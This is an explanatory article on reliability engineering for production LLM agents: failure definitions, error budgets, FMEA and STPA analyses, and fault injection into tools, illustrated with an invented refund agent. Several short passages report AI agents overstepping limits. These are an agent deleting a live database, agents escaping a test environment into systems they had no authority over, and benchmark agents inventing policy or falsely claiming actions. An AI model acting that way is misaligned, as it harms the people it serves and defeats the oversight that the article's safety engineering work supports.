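# Reliability engineering for production LLM agents: from stress tests to fail-safes and monitoring

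## What a production agent is, and the reliability engineering it borrows from

Reliability engineering for production LLM agents means measuring how often an agent does its job correctly, finding out how it fails, and building safeguards to limit the damage. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model completes a task by choosing a series of actions and carrying them out with tools. "Production" means live use, where customers or staff depend on the results. Companies use these agents to change orders, close support tickets, edit code and move money. The methods for keeping them reliable come mostly from older fields: the theory of dependable computing, the practice Google calls site reliability engineering, and chaos engineering, the name Netflix engineers gave to deliberately breaking live systems.

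### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that turns this text into action. It runs the agent's loop, calls the tools, handles errors and enforces limits. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the model and harness as one system to engineer, because the agent's behaviour comes from interactions among the model, the control logic, the stored state and the tool interfaces.

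A refund agent for an invented shop, with invented numbers, will serve as an example. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and descriptions of four tools, which look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund and send a message. The model returns a structured request to look up the order. The harness passes the request to the shop's order system and adds the result to the model's next input. A request and the result or error it produces make up a tool call. Three more tool calls check the refund policy, issue the refund and send the customer a message. The harness ends the loop when the model returns a reply with no tool request. A run is the whole attempt, from the customer's request to the final state of the shop's records.

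This invented agent takes 2,000 requests a day, and each leads to one refund call to an outside payment company's service. On 0.5% of calls, the service pays the refund but its response gets lost, so the harness records a timeout. That makes 10 lost responses a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. Each time, the customer has the money, but from inside the agent it looks the same as if the call had never reached the service.

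### Why agents fail differently from ordinary software

Unlike most programs, a language model usually does not do the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. At each step it computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks among them partly by chance, so two runs of one task can take different paths. After a timeout, the refund agent might look up the order again in one run and repeat the refund in the next. Ge and colleagues note that an edit to a prompt, a tool or the execution logic can also alter behaviour that a team had already tested and accepted.

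An agent's wrong result can also look like a success. An ordinary program that crashes usually leaves an error code, but an agent that has refunded the wrong order still ends with a polite confirmation, and a monitor that watches for crashes will count the run as a success. Ge and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic in which users complained that its research agent missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools until they added detailed records of each run.

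An agent also affects things outside itself. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas an agent has already acted. Running the task again does not return the money or restore the data. In 2025, for example, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. All of these problems can occur in a single run of the refund agent, if a response is lost, the model happens to retry, and the agent then reports success to a customer it has refunded twice.

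### How companies deploy them

So far companies have dealt with these problems mostly by limiting what agents can do on their own. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question on autonomy, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of leaving the plan to the model. Some teams also restricted the agent's access. One team's agent investigates incidents and writes bug reports for engineers to review, but it cannot change the production system.

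People also do much of the checking. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used a second language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so human review is the most common check but may not be the main one in every system. Pan and colleagues' summary, that agents depend primarily on human evaluation, is therefore slightly stronger than the figures support. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with known right answers) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between versions.

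The study's main finding is that reliability is the biggest difficulty in development. In the survey, about 38% of practitioners ranked "core technical performance" as their top priority, while 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. That first category is broad, covering robustness and scalability as well as reliability. The interviews support the finding in more detail, with teams describing test sets that covered too few cases, errors that grew with the complexity of the task, and older company systems that were hard to connect.

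These samples are small and drawn largely from the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed rates. The teams also used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which have since had several successors, so the ten-step figure in particular may have changed. Ge and colleagues found that testing attracts the largest share of research on engineering agents, but that few studies draw on sustained operation.

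Staff can review only a limited number of an agent's runs. Spending two minutes on each of the hypothetical agent's 2,000 daily refunds would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight people working full shifts, which may defeat the purpose of having the agent. Most runs will therefore have to go through without human review, and the older engineering disciplines offer a good deal of guidance on how to make that tolerable.

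### Fault, error, failure and fail-safe

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

A refund illustrates these distinctions. The network drops a response, which is a fault outside the agent. This does harm only because the harness records every timeout as "refund not made", which is a fault inside the agent. The resulting error is that the agent's records show no refund while the payment company's records show one. The failure occurs when the agent pays again. If the model happens to look up the payment first, the error disappears and no failure follows. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault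 dormant while it produces no error and active when it does. The faulty timeout rule is dormant on about 1,990 calls a day and active on the other ten, so a handful of test runs will probably miss it.

In their taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against what the system is for, not only its written specification, so an agent's run can follow every instruction and still fail. They accept that this makes some failures disputable. A wrong result that looks finished is an example of what they call an unsignaled failure, in which the service goes wrong and no detecting mechanism gives a warning. Detectors can also raise false alarms.

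Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, has a strict and a looser definition of "fail-safe". Under the strict one, in *fail-safe* (2017), a system must be able to enter or remain in a safe state when a failure occurs. The looser one, in *fail-safe* (2015), requires only that the system preserve safety, and a note adds that engineers should define the safe conditions for each application. Avižienis and colleagues define the term by the consequences of failure. They call a system fail-safe if, to an acceptable extent, all its failures are minor, meaning that the harm is about the same size as the benefit of correct service.

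The note about defining safe conditions is important for agents because stopping may not be safe. Stopping is usually safe for a lift or a level crossing, but a refund agent that stops after a timeout leaves an open order, a customer who may or may not have been paid, and no message to anyone. The shop has to decide what a harmless state would be, for instance one in which the agent makes no second payment and a member of staff has the case in a queue. A cap on the size of each refund limits the loss without putting the agent into a safe state. For agents, it is therefore more useful to define a fail-safe broadly, as any mechanism that puts the system in a harmless state, or limits the damage, when something fails.

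### How much failure to allow

No agent will get every refund right, so the shop needs to set a limit on how many mistakes it will accept. Site reliability engineering calls this limit an error budget. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on the subject, distinguishes the indicator, which is a measurement of the service, from the service level objective (SLO), which is the target for that measurement. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends using the ratio of good events to all events as the indicator. The error budget is 100% minus the objective. A service with a 99.9% objective and 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors, so an outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

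Google considers an objective of 100% a mistake because each further step towards it takes more resources and is less noticeable to users, and because a team that is allowed no failures can't change anything. The error budget therefore lets the team release new versions until it runs out, after which repairs come first.

The hypothetical refund agent handles 60,000 requests in a 30-day month, so a 99.9% objective gives it an error budget of 60 requests. It also has 300 lost responses a month. If one in five of those led to a double payment, that fault alone would use up the budget.

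The method needs two changes before it fits an agent. The first is to the definition of a good event. In its worked example of a mobile game, Google counts a request as failed if the server returns an error code in the 500 range, and as successful otherwise. By that measure, nearly every double refund is a success. Google does tell teams to track whether the right answer was returned, but adds that correctness is often a property of the data and so isn't usually the reliability engineers' responsibility. For an agent, it almost has to be their responsibility, and the indicator has to come from the payment records.

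The other change is to weight failures by severity, because a plain ratio counts them all equally. Google's *Embracing Risk* contrasts a contacts application that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The first problem should be fixed quickly, while the second may justify taking the whole service down. A late reply and a double refund differ similarly, and a shop that counted both against one error budget could stay within it while steadily losing money.

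### Breaking things on purpose

Budgets and definitions don't show where failures will come from. To study this in large conventional systems, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five widely used data storage and processing systems: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop file system, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, but its error-handling code then responded incorrectly.

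Much of that code was plainly bad. In a quarter of the catastrophic cases, the handler ignored the error or only logged it, and in one case the programmers had left a "TODO" note where the handling should have been. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the underlying fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is biased, because errors that software handles correctly never become failure reports. The 92% is therefore a share of catastrophic failures and can't be used to estimate how often error handling goes wrong.

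The general lesson that the response to a small error often does more damage than the error itself also applies to agents, as the double refund shows. The remedies need more care. In one HBase case, the database lost data because the handler only logged a failed operation. The developers fixed this by adding a retry, but in a refund agent the retry pays the customer twice.

Error handling also has to be tested differently in agents. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of all the failures they sampled were deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs would always reproduce them. For many faulty error handlers, a single test that reached the code would have exposed the fault. An agent's harness often passes the error message to the model and uses the model's output to determine the next step, so the response to the same error can vary between runs. One good response to a timeout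 shows that the agent can respond well, but is little evidence of how often it will. Single tests still work well for the harness's fixed code, which is a reason to put as much of the error handling there as possible.

Chaos engineering is the best-known way of producing such errors on purpose. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production, and cites the same 92% figure as a reason to test more than the cases in which everything works. Netflix, where Basiri and colleagues worked, began with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when engineers could respond. The later method is closer to a controlled trial. Engineers choose a measure of normal service that reflects what users get, which at Netflix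 was the number of video streams started per second. They divide a small share of users into two groups and introduce a fault for one of them, for example by failing every request to the service that stores where a viewer stopped watching. They then try to disprove the hypothesis that both groups will keep starting streams at the same rate.

The design suits the refund agent well. Engineers would measure the share of requests with exactly one correct refund in the payment records, and would deliberately drop a response as the fault. Since 2025, researchers have begun injecting faults of this kind into agents' tools.

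The principle that experiments should run in production is awkward to apply here. Basiri and colleagues defend it because no test environment reproduces everything about the live one. In the Netflix example above, a bad result meant that some viewers had to find their place in a film again, but at the shop it means real money is paid twice. Basiri and colleagues leave engineers to judge the balance between realism and harm, and practitioners seem to find this difficult even with ordinary software. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering practice, researchers were surprised to find fewer sources on production experiments than on the method's other main principles. For an agent that moves money, it is sensible to start with a simulated payment service and delay live trials until the shop has something in place to stop the second payment.

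## Defining failure and choosing what to test

Before engineers test a fault, such as dropped responses from a payment service, even in simulation, they need to know which results would count as failures and why to test that fault before others. To prepare, they first write down the conditions in which the agent should work, then list the ways it could fail, rank those failures by severity, estimate how often the conditions for each one arise, and set limits.

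### What a reliability claim has to contain

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and evidence. The envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers.

Suppose the invented shop announces that its refund agent is 99% reliable. If the shop hasn't defined failure, it might be counting double refunds as successes. If it hasn't stated an envelope, the figure might come from short messages about single items, while many real customers write about orders with several. The evidence depends on both, because a test can reveal only the failures it can detect, under the conditions it covers. Evidence also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie want teams to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes.

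*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a complete reliability claim for a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes. The company accepts a version only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. Serious failures might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or telling a customer that a dispute is resolved when it isn't. The 2.5% threshold is hypothetical, but the claim specifies the customers, the version, the unit (one conversation) and the failures that count.

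*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is more cautious, describing failure, the pattern of use and the operating conditions as ill-defined at present for LLM agents, and treating this as a reason to formalise them eventually. This seems right for agents in general, but a team with one agent and four tools can define all three for itself.

The refund agent's invented operating envelope covers customers who write in English about orders up to 90 days old, and allows one refund of up to £200 per order. It specifies the model version, the instructions and the four tools, and assumes that up to 0.5% of payment responses get lost. Gift cards and suspected fraud are outside the envelope, so the agent must pass those cases to staff. The team should test that handover too, since customers won't know which requests the envelope excludes.

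### Listing the failures

The obvious failures are wrong final states: the agent refunds the wrong order, pays the wrong amount, pays twice or doesn't pay at all. The list should also include forbidden actions on the way to a correct result, which a check of the payment records would miss. For example, the agent might refund the correct amount after opening another customer's order, or skip the policy check and happen to make the right decision.

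Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under written policies. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 also acted as the judge, reading full transcripts for breaches such as a disallowed action, an invented policy, or a false claim to have taken an action. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained at least one breach, depending on the model and the type of task. GPT-5 completed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but 24% when a breach counted as a failure.

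The scoring gave an unanswered question the same weight as a forbidden action, so these figures are not rates of dangerous behaviour, a limit Cao and colleagues acknowledge. In the airline tasks, about 35% of GPT-5's breaches were actions that violated policy and 30% were false statements about the policy. The researchers read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags, but this check could not reveal breaches the judge had missed.

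The team must also decide how to score a handover to staff. Pan, Hong and Xie count a handover as a success when the agent has detected that its reasoning lacks support. But if every handover counted as a success, an agent that handed over every request would score 100%, so needless handovers should be listed as a mild failure.

### Four levels of failure

A list of failures written from memory will have gaps. Pan, Hong and Xie sort AI failures into four levels, which a team can use to look for failures it missed.

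Component failures arise in the model, the data or a tool. For example, a shop's order system might rename a field, causing the agent to read the delivery charge as the price of a kettle. In an operating-loop failure, the cycle of deciding, acting and checking goes wrong, even though each step can look plausible. For example, the agent might repeat a refund after a timeout without checking whether the first refund went through.

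Failures of agent conduct are actions outside the agent's authority. For example, an agent with a £200 refund limit might grant a £350 refund because the customer insists. Network and governance failures come from the way several agents, or the people around them, work together. The shop might add another agent to approve refunds but show it only the refund agent's summary, so it approves the same mistakes. The shop might also not assign any employee to compare approvals with payments.

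One incident can involve all four levels. Pan, Hong and Xie cite recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents reached real systems. An agent found a network route out, continued past the boundary of its test environment, affected systems it had no authority to touch, and exposed weak oversight by the people running the test. Because the levels overlap, they are a poor basis for counting failures, but they help in choosing remedies. For example, preventing an agent from exceeding its refund limit requires a permission check outside the model, and checking the format of the order system's data would not help.

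### Severity and exposure

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity classes from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure compromises the whole process, and the operator should halt automated work. A critical failure produces a materially wrong result, which a person must review before anyone relies on it. A marginal failure leaves a degraded but usable result, and occasional sampling is enough. A negligible failure has little effect. For the refund agent, a stream of payments to the wrong accounts would be catastrophic, one double refund would be critical, a correct refund that arrives a day late would be marginal, and a clumsy sentence would be negligible.

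Boston and colleagues tried the classes on 220 runs of an early-stage auditing system with synthetic documents. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. However, the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones, so the saving in labour does little to show whether the important failures reached a person.

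Exposure is how often the conditions for a failure arise, counted in runs, tool calls or hours. Without it, a count of failures can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie show this with reports from self-driving car tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 cases in which a car left autonomous mode and Zoox recorded only 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo).

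Fault counts are also a poor measure of reliability, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

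Pan, Hong and Xie combine frequency and severity in a simple formula:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

R is the risk per run, P(violation) is the probability that a run contains a violation, and the last term is the average severity of the violations that occur. In an invented example, two versions of the refund agent each handle 60,000 requests a month. The older version fails 600 times, and each failure costs £5 of staff time, so its risk is 1% × £5, or 5p per request. The newer version fails 60 times. Fifty-nine of those failures cost £5 each, but in the other one the agent works through a list of old orders and wrongly refunds £20,000. The average failure therefore costs about £338, and the risk is 0.1% × £338, or about 34p per request. The newer version's expected loss is nearly seven times the older version's, even though its success rate is 99.9% rather than 99%.

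A test would probably not reveal this, because 1,000 representative runs have a less than 2% chance of including the £20,000 failure. Without that failure, the newer version looks ten times better. Pan, Hong and Xie state without data that such uneven severity is common among agents, but it is plausible for any agent that can repeat an action many times. The formula is therefore useful for ranking failures whose costs the team can estimate, but the worst classes need separate limits.

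### One row of a failure analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an established way to record all this. Engineers ask how each part of a system could fail and give each failure a row in a worksheet. The version for AI by Pan, Hong and Xie has columns for the failure mode, its level, causes, detection signals and controls. The invented example below adds columns for severity and exposure.

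| Column | What the team enters | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | What goes wrong, as seen from outside | Refund paid twice |
| Level | Where the failure arises | Operating loop |
| Causes | Faults and conditions that produce it | A response gets lost, the harness records "refund not made", and the model repeats the call |
| Severity | The class of harm | Critical |
| Exposure | How often the conditions arise | 300 lost responses in 60,000 refund calls a month |
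| Detection signals | What would reveal it | Two payments for one order in the payment company's records |
| Controls | What would prevent or limit it | Look up the payment before any retry; send the case to staff if the lookup fails |

Each cause leads to the next, so a control that stops any one of them will prevent this version of the failure. Engineers can also turn the row into a test by dropping the response and counting the payments. The row's figures are initial estimates, which the team can correct later from its log of failures and repairs (a FRACAS).

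### Failures in which no part fails

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that FMEA examines components one at a time and assumes that accidents come from component failures. They argue that many accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs were known to produce false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this, so the software interpreted the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

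Their alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses that stakeholders want to prevent and the system states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a harmful one, or give one too early, too late or in the wrong order. It can also stop a continuous command, such as braking, too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analysts look for the causes of these unsafe commands. Often the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls, no longer matches reality.

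In the refund agent's case, the loss is money paid to people who aren't owed it, and the command to examine is "issue refund". Withholding the command can leave a customer with a broken kettle and no refund. Giving it too early can mean paying before the shop has received goods that the customer had to return. Giving it at all does harm if the customer already has the money, which can happen because a response was lost or because the customer complained to their bank and the bank reversed the original card payment. In the bank's case, the customer is paid twice even though the bank, the agent and the payment company all follow their rules. The cause is missing feedback, since the order lookup doesn't show bank reversals.

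A team that checked each part in turn would find no failed part to record for the bank reversal. FMEA is better suited to faults such as the renamed field or the lost response, and to recording how often each occurs and which signal would reveal it. The version by Pan, Hong and Xie partly answers the objection because it also covers interfaces, conduct and networks of agents.

Leveson and Thomas also doubt that analysts can assign probabilities to software failures, because software doesn't fail at random. This objection is weaker for an agent, because its model's output is partly random. Engineers can measure, for example, how often the agent repeats a refund after a timeout.

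Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything older methods found and more, at lower cost. But they advocate the method, and the handbook cites workshop presentations instead of describing the comparisons. STPA can also produce a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 commands could yield 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that lead to losses. The refund agent is simpler. Only two of its four tools change anything outside it, so a first pass has at most eight kinds of unsafe command to consider.

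*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In the example, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the nature of the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though the calendar and email tools both work correctly. From the user's interest in privacy, the researchers derive a rule that software outside the agent could enforce: an email must exclude any data that is private from its recipient. They checked their rules in a formal model, not on a live agent, so they showed that STPA can produce enforceable rules but not that those rules reduce failures in use. For a small agent, it makes sense to apply STPA to the tools that change something and then enter the results as FMEA rows.

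### Sharing out the tests

The analysis will produce more cases than the team can test equally thoroughly. For conventional software, John Musa addressed this problem with the operational profile, a complete list of the tasks users give a system, with the probability of each. In an example from his course slides (Musa, 1999), fax calls make up 15% of a telephone service's use, so they get 15% of the test cases.

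In a hypothetical profile for the refund agent, 70% of requests concern damaged goods, 20% missing parcels, 8% changes of mind and 2% orders that have already had a partial refund. A set of 500 test runs would therefore include 350, 100, 40 and 10 of these requests, respectively. The wording should also vary within each group. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only a prompt's format changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older and fairly small model, by up to 76 percentage points.

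The profile can change the result as much as the agent does. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a study that Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user with 90% of tasks like the easier set would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The study used benchmark data instead of a real profile and leaves deriving profiles from actual use to future work. The shop can start building its profile from old support tickets, though customers may write differently to an agent.

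Proportional testing often misses rare, severe failures. If 0.5% of calls lose their responses, 500 representative runs would contain two or three lost responses. If the agent paid twice after one in five of them, the test would show no double payment about 60% of the time. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a tutorial on Musa's method, Williams (2014) therefore considers how critical each task is as well as the profile.

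The team therefore needs a representative set of runs to estimate how the agent will perform in use, and a separate set that targets severe failures. Zhao warns against reading the failure rate of a targeted set as the production rate, but the team can convert one to the other if it knows how often the tested fault occurs in production. If engineers drop the response in 200 runs and the agent pays twice in 40, the failure rate under that fault is 20%. Multiplying this by the 0.5% of calls that lose a response gives 0.1% of requests, or about 60 double payments a month.

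### Setting the targets

The invented shop sets its actual target at 97%, rather than the 99.9% used earlier to show how an error budget works. A 97% target allows 1,800 failures in 60,000 requests a month, or about 60 a day. If each takes ten minutes to fix, staff need ten hours a day for repairs. The shop can accept that because it expects nearly all of these failures to be late replies, needless handovers and other mistakes that staff can correct.

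Wrong payments have a separate budget of six a month, or one in 10,000 requests, and each one also counts against the general budget of 1,800. The 60 double payments estimated above would use about 3% of the general budget but ten times the separate one. Catastrophic failures have a monthly budget of zero, and a single one stops the agent.

Engineers also use these limits to decide what result to look for when they inject the fault. The shop allots half of its six permitted wrong payments to lost responses and leaves the rest for bank reversals, misread prices and other causes. That allows three double payments among 300 lost responses, so the agent may pay twice in no more than 1% of the runs in which a response is lost.

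## Injecting faults into an agent's tools and services

The shop wants to know whether its refund agent pays twice in more than 1% of runs where a response is lost. Live traffic would take 20 days to supply 200 lost responses, and any double payments would be real. With fault injection, deliberately causing a chosen fault to see what the system does, engineers get 200 lost responses from 200 test runs. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty messages between agents, also argues for injection because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in live use.

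### Where to put the injector

Engineers usually inject faults between the agent and its tools, where they can do so without changing either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCP-Injector, which does this for agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such calls. On each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments and determines whether to inject a fault, and which one. It then passes the call on or interferes with it, and writes a log entry.

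Engineers can also interfere with the model's replies. AgentChaos, a toolkit by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), alters replies at the connection to the model's service, for example by cutting them short or emptying them. In the refund agent, cutting a reply short would test whether the harness detects an incomplete tool request before acting on it.

For any tool that changes something, it also matters whether the fault comes before or after the action. When MCP-Injector simulates an error or a missing response, it does not forward the call, so the real service does nothing and a retry is safe. The shop is worried about a fault after the refund, when the customer already has the money. To reproduce this, the injector must forward the refund, let a simulated payment service record it, and then discard the response. The shop should test both cases, because the agent can't tell them apart.

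### Which faults to inject

MCP-Injector can cause six kinds of fault. In two of them, the response arrives late or not at all. In the other four, the response contains an explicit error message, output of the wrong type (such as a word in place of a number), a wrong answer in the right format, or a small slip such as one changed character.

The strength of each fault needs some thought, because a fault that is too strong can turn into a different one. Iannillo and colleagues set the delay at 30 seconds, half the connection's 60-second timeout, because a longer delay could end in no response at all. To create wrong answers, they replace about 35% of the words in a response, because software usually can't read a fully scrambled one, and the fault would then be malformed output. MCP-Injector does not cover truncated responses, missing results or changes to a tool's format, such as a renamed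 field in the shop's order system, so the shop would have to add those itself.

Agents tend to handle faults better when the tool reports an error. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations on twelve kinds of fault, with ten tests per kind. On average, they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests for faults in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for faults in data quality.

For the invented refund agent, a first set of faults might look like this:

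| Fault | What the injector does | End state that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns "service unavailable" without forwarding the refund | One payment after a retry, or no payment and a case with staff |
| Delay | Forwards the refund and holds the response for 30 seconds | One payment |
| Silence | Forwards the refund and discards the response | One payment |
| Malformed output | Removes the price from the order lookup | One correct payment after a second lookup, or no payment and a case with staff |
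| Plausible wrong value | Changes a kettle's price in the order lookup from £24 to £42 | No payment above £24 |

No model could detect the last fault by reasoning alone, since £42 is a believable price for a kettle. The test is still useful, because the shop learns from a failure that it needs to compare the price with another record, such as the original card payment.

### How long each fault lasts

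The right response to a fault depends on how long it lasts. A transient fault goes away by itself, so retrying is usually correct if the action hasn't already happened. A permanent fault affects every call until somebody repairs it, so the agent has to find another way or stop and report the problem. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts.

MCP-Injector simulates a transient fault by disrupting one call and then resetting, and a permanent fault by disrupting every later matching call. For an intermittent fault, it keeps the fault enabled for about four calls on average and disrupts each with a set probability.

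A tool's error message often indicates whether a fault is transient or permanent. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses messages such as "too many requests" for transient faults and "tool permanently removed" for permanent ones. Agents don't always use this information. Iannillo and colleagues read the reasoning that a model produced in one agent framework and found no case where it correctly distinguished a permanent fault from a transient one. It typically guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a similar tool. In the longest such sequence, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

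The refund agent therefore needs at least two versions of the payment test. In one, the injector discards a single response and the payment service then works normally. In the other, the service stays down for the whole run, and the agent should stop trying and pass the case to staff.

### Seeding and logging the faults

MCP-Injector chooses its faults using a seed, a starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable, so the same seed and the same series of tool calls produce the same faults. But the agent may make different calls on the next run and meet the faults at different points.

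Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by tying each fault to a particular tool and choosing the faulty response in advance. If the agent can choose among equivalent tools, the fault applies to whichever one it uses first. The shop could similarly specify "the first refund call" instead of "the fourth tool call", which might be a refund in one run and a policy check in another.

The log should record the faults that actually occurred as well as the ones engineers planned. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on had no fault. The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and in the other 26 the injector had chosen an intermittent fault that never took effect. Excluding these runs changes the measured fall in the average task score from 60% to 67%. The shop should likewise divide its double payments by the number of runs in which the injector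 dropped a response.

Engineers also need to connect each fault to what the agent did next. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step in the same kind of trace (the linked record of a run) it produces for normal runs. The model's input should not include this mark, because the model might behave differently if its input reveals the test.

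It is hard to work out afterwards which fault occurred. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether language models could identify the type and location of a fault from traces with the fault labels removed. The models had low accuracy on the 275 traces, which covered five systems, ten fault types and some runs without faults.

The injector might also disturb the agent, for example by slowing its calls. To check this, Iannillo and colleagues ran every task without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. The injector added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call and made no statistically significant difference to the scores after correction for multiple comparisons.

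### Checking the end state

An end-state check scores a run by what changed in the outside system, not by what the agent says. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) uses fixed rules of this kind for simulated meetings, flights, support tickets and shop orders. For a flight, the rule looks up the reservation and checks that it is confirmed and in the right passenger's name.

Iannillo and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to grade each run against a list of criteria. Their case studies show how this grading can go wrong under faults. In a unit-conversion task, the agent called no tools, did the calculations from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. In a map task, the agent said it couldn't use the search tool, offered to try another approach, and scored zero. Such a grader could score a refund agent that falsely confirms a payment above one that admits it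 can't confirm the payment and asks staff for help.

In the dropped-response test, the shop should wait until all delayed requests have finished before checking the simulated payment records for exactly one correct refund, because a second refund could arrive after the agent's last message. If the payment service stays unavailable, the rule should also require an open case in the staff queue.

### The MCP-Injector experiment

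Iannillo and colleagues based the frequency of each injected fault on reports of real faults. They collected discussions of bugs and proposed changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers, and kept 57,240 threads after filtering. GPT-4o classified the threads by type of failure and persistence, and two researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 to check its reliability. Most threads did not describe a failure. Of the 13,824 that went into the fault mix, 91.3% described permanent faults, and 71.2% described explicit errors.

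The mix reflects how often people report each fault, which isn't the same as how often it happens. Few users would report a timeout that disappeared on the second attempt, and Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile for this reason. Only four of the 13,824 threads describe a response that went missing once, so a test using this mix would almost never include the fault the shop cares about most. The shop should take its fault frequencies from its own payment logs.

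The experiment ran 25 tasks on two models and three agent frameworks under three conditions: no injector, a passive injector and an active injector. It repeated each combination three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

Injecting faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Depending on the model and framework, 88% to 97% of runs still completed, compared with 95% to 100% when the injector was passive, so a monitor that counted completed runs would have shown only a small problem. Among tasks that the agent completed both with and without faults, the average score still fell by 57%, so runs that stopped early do not account for most of the drop.

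The 120B model kept no larger share of its score than the 20B model. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval is wide (−0.39 to 0.37), so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either model.

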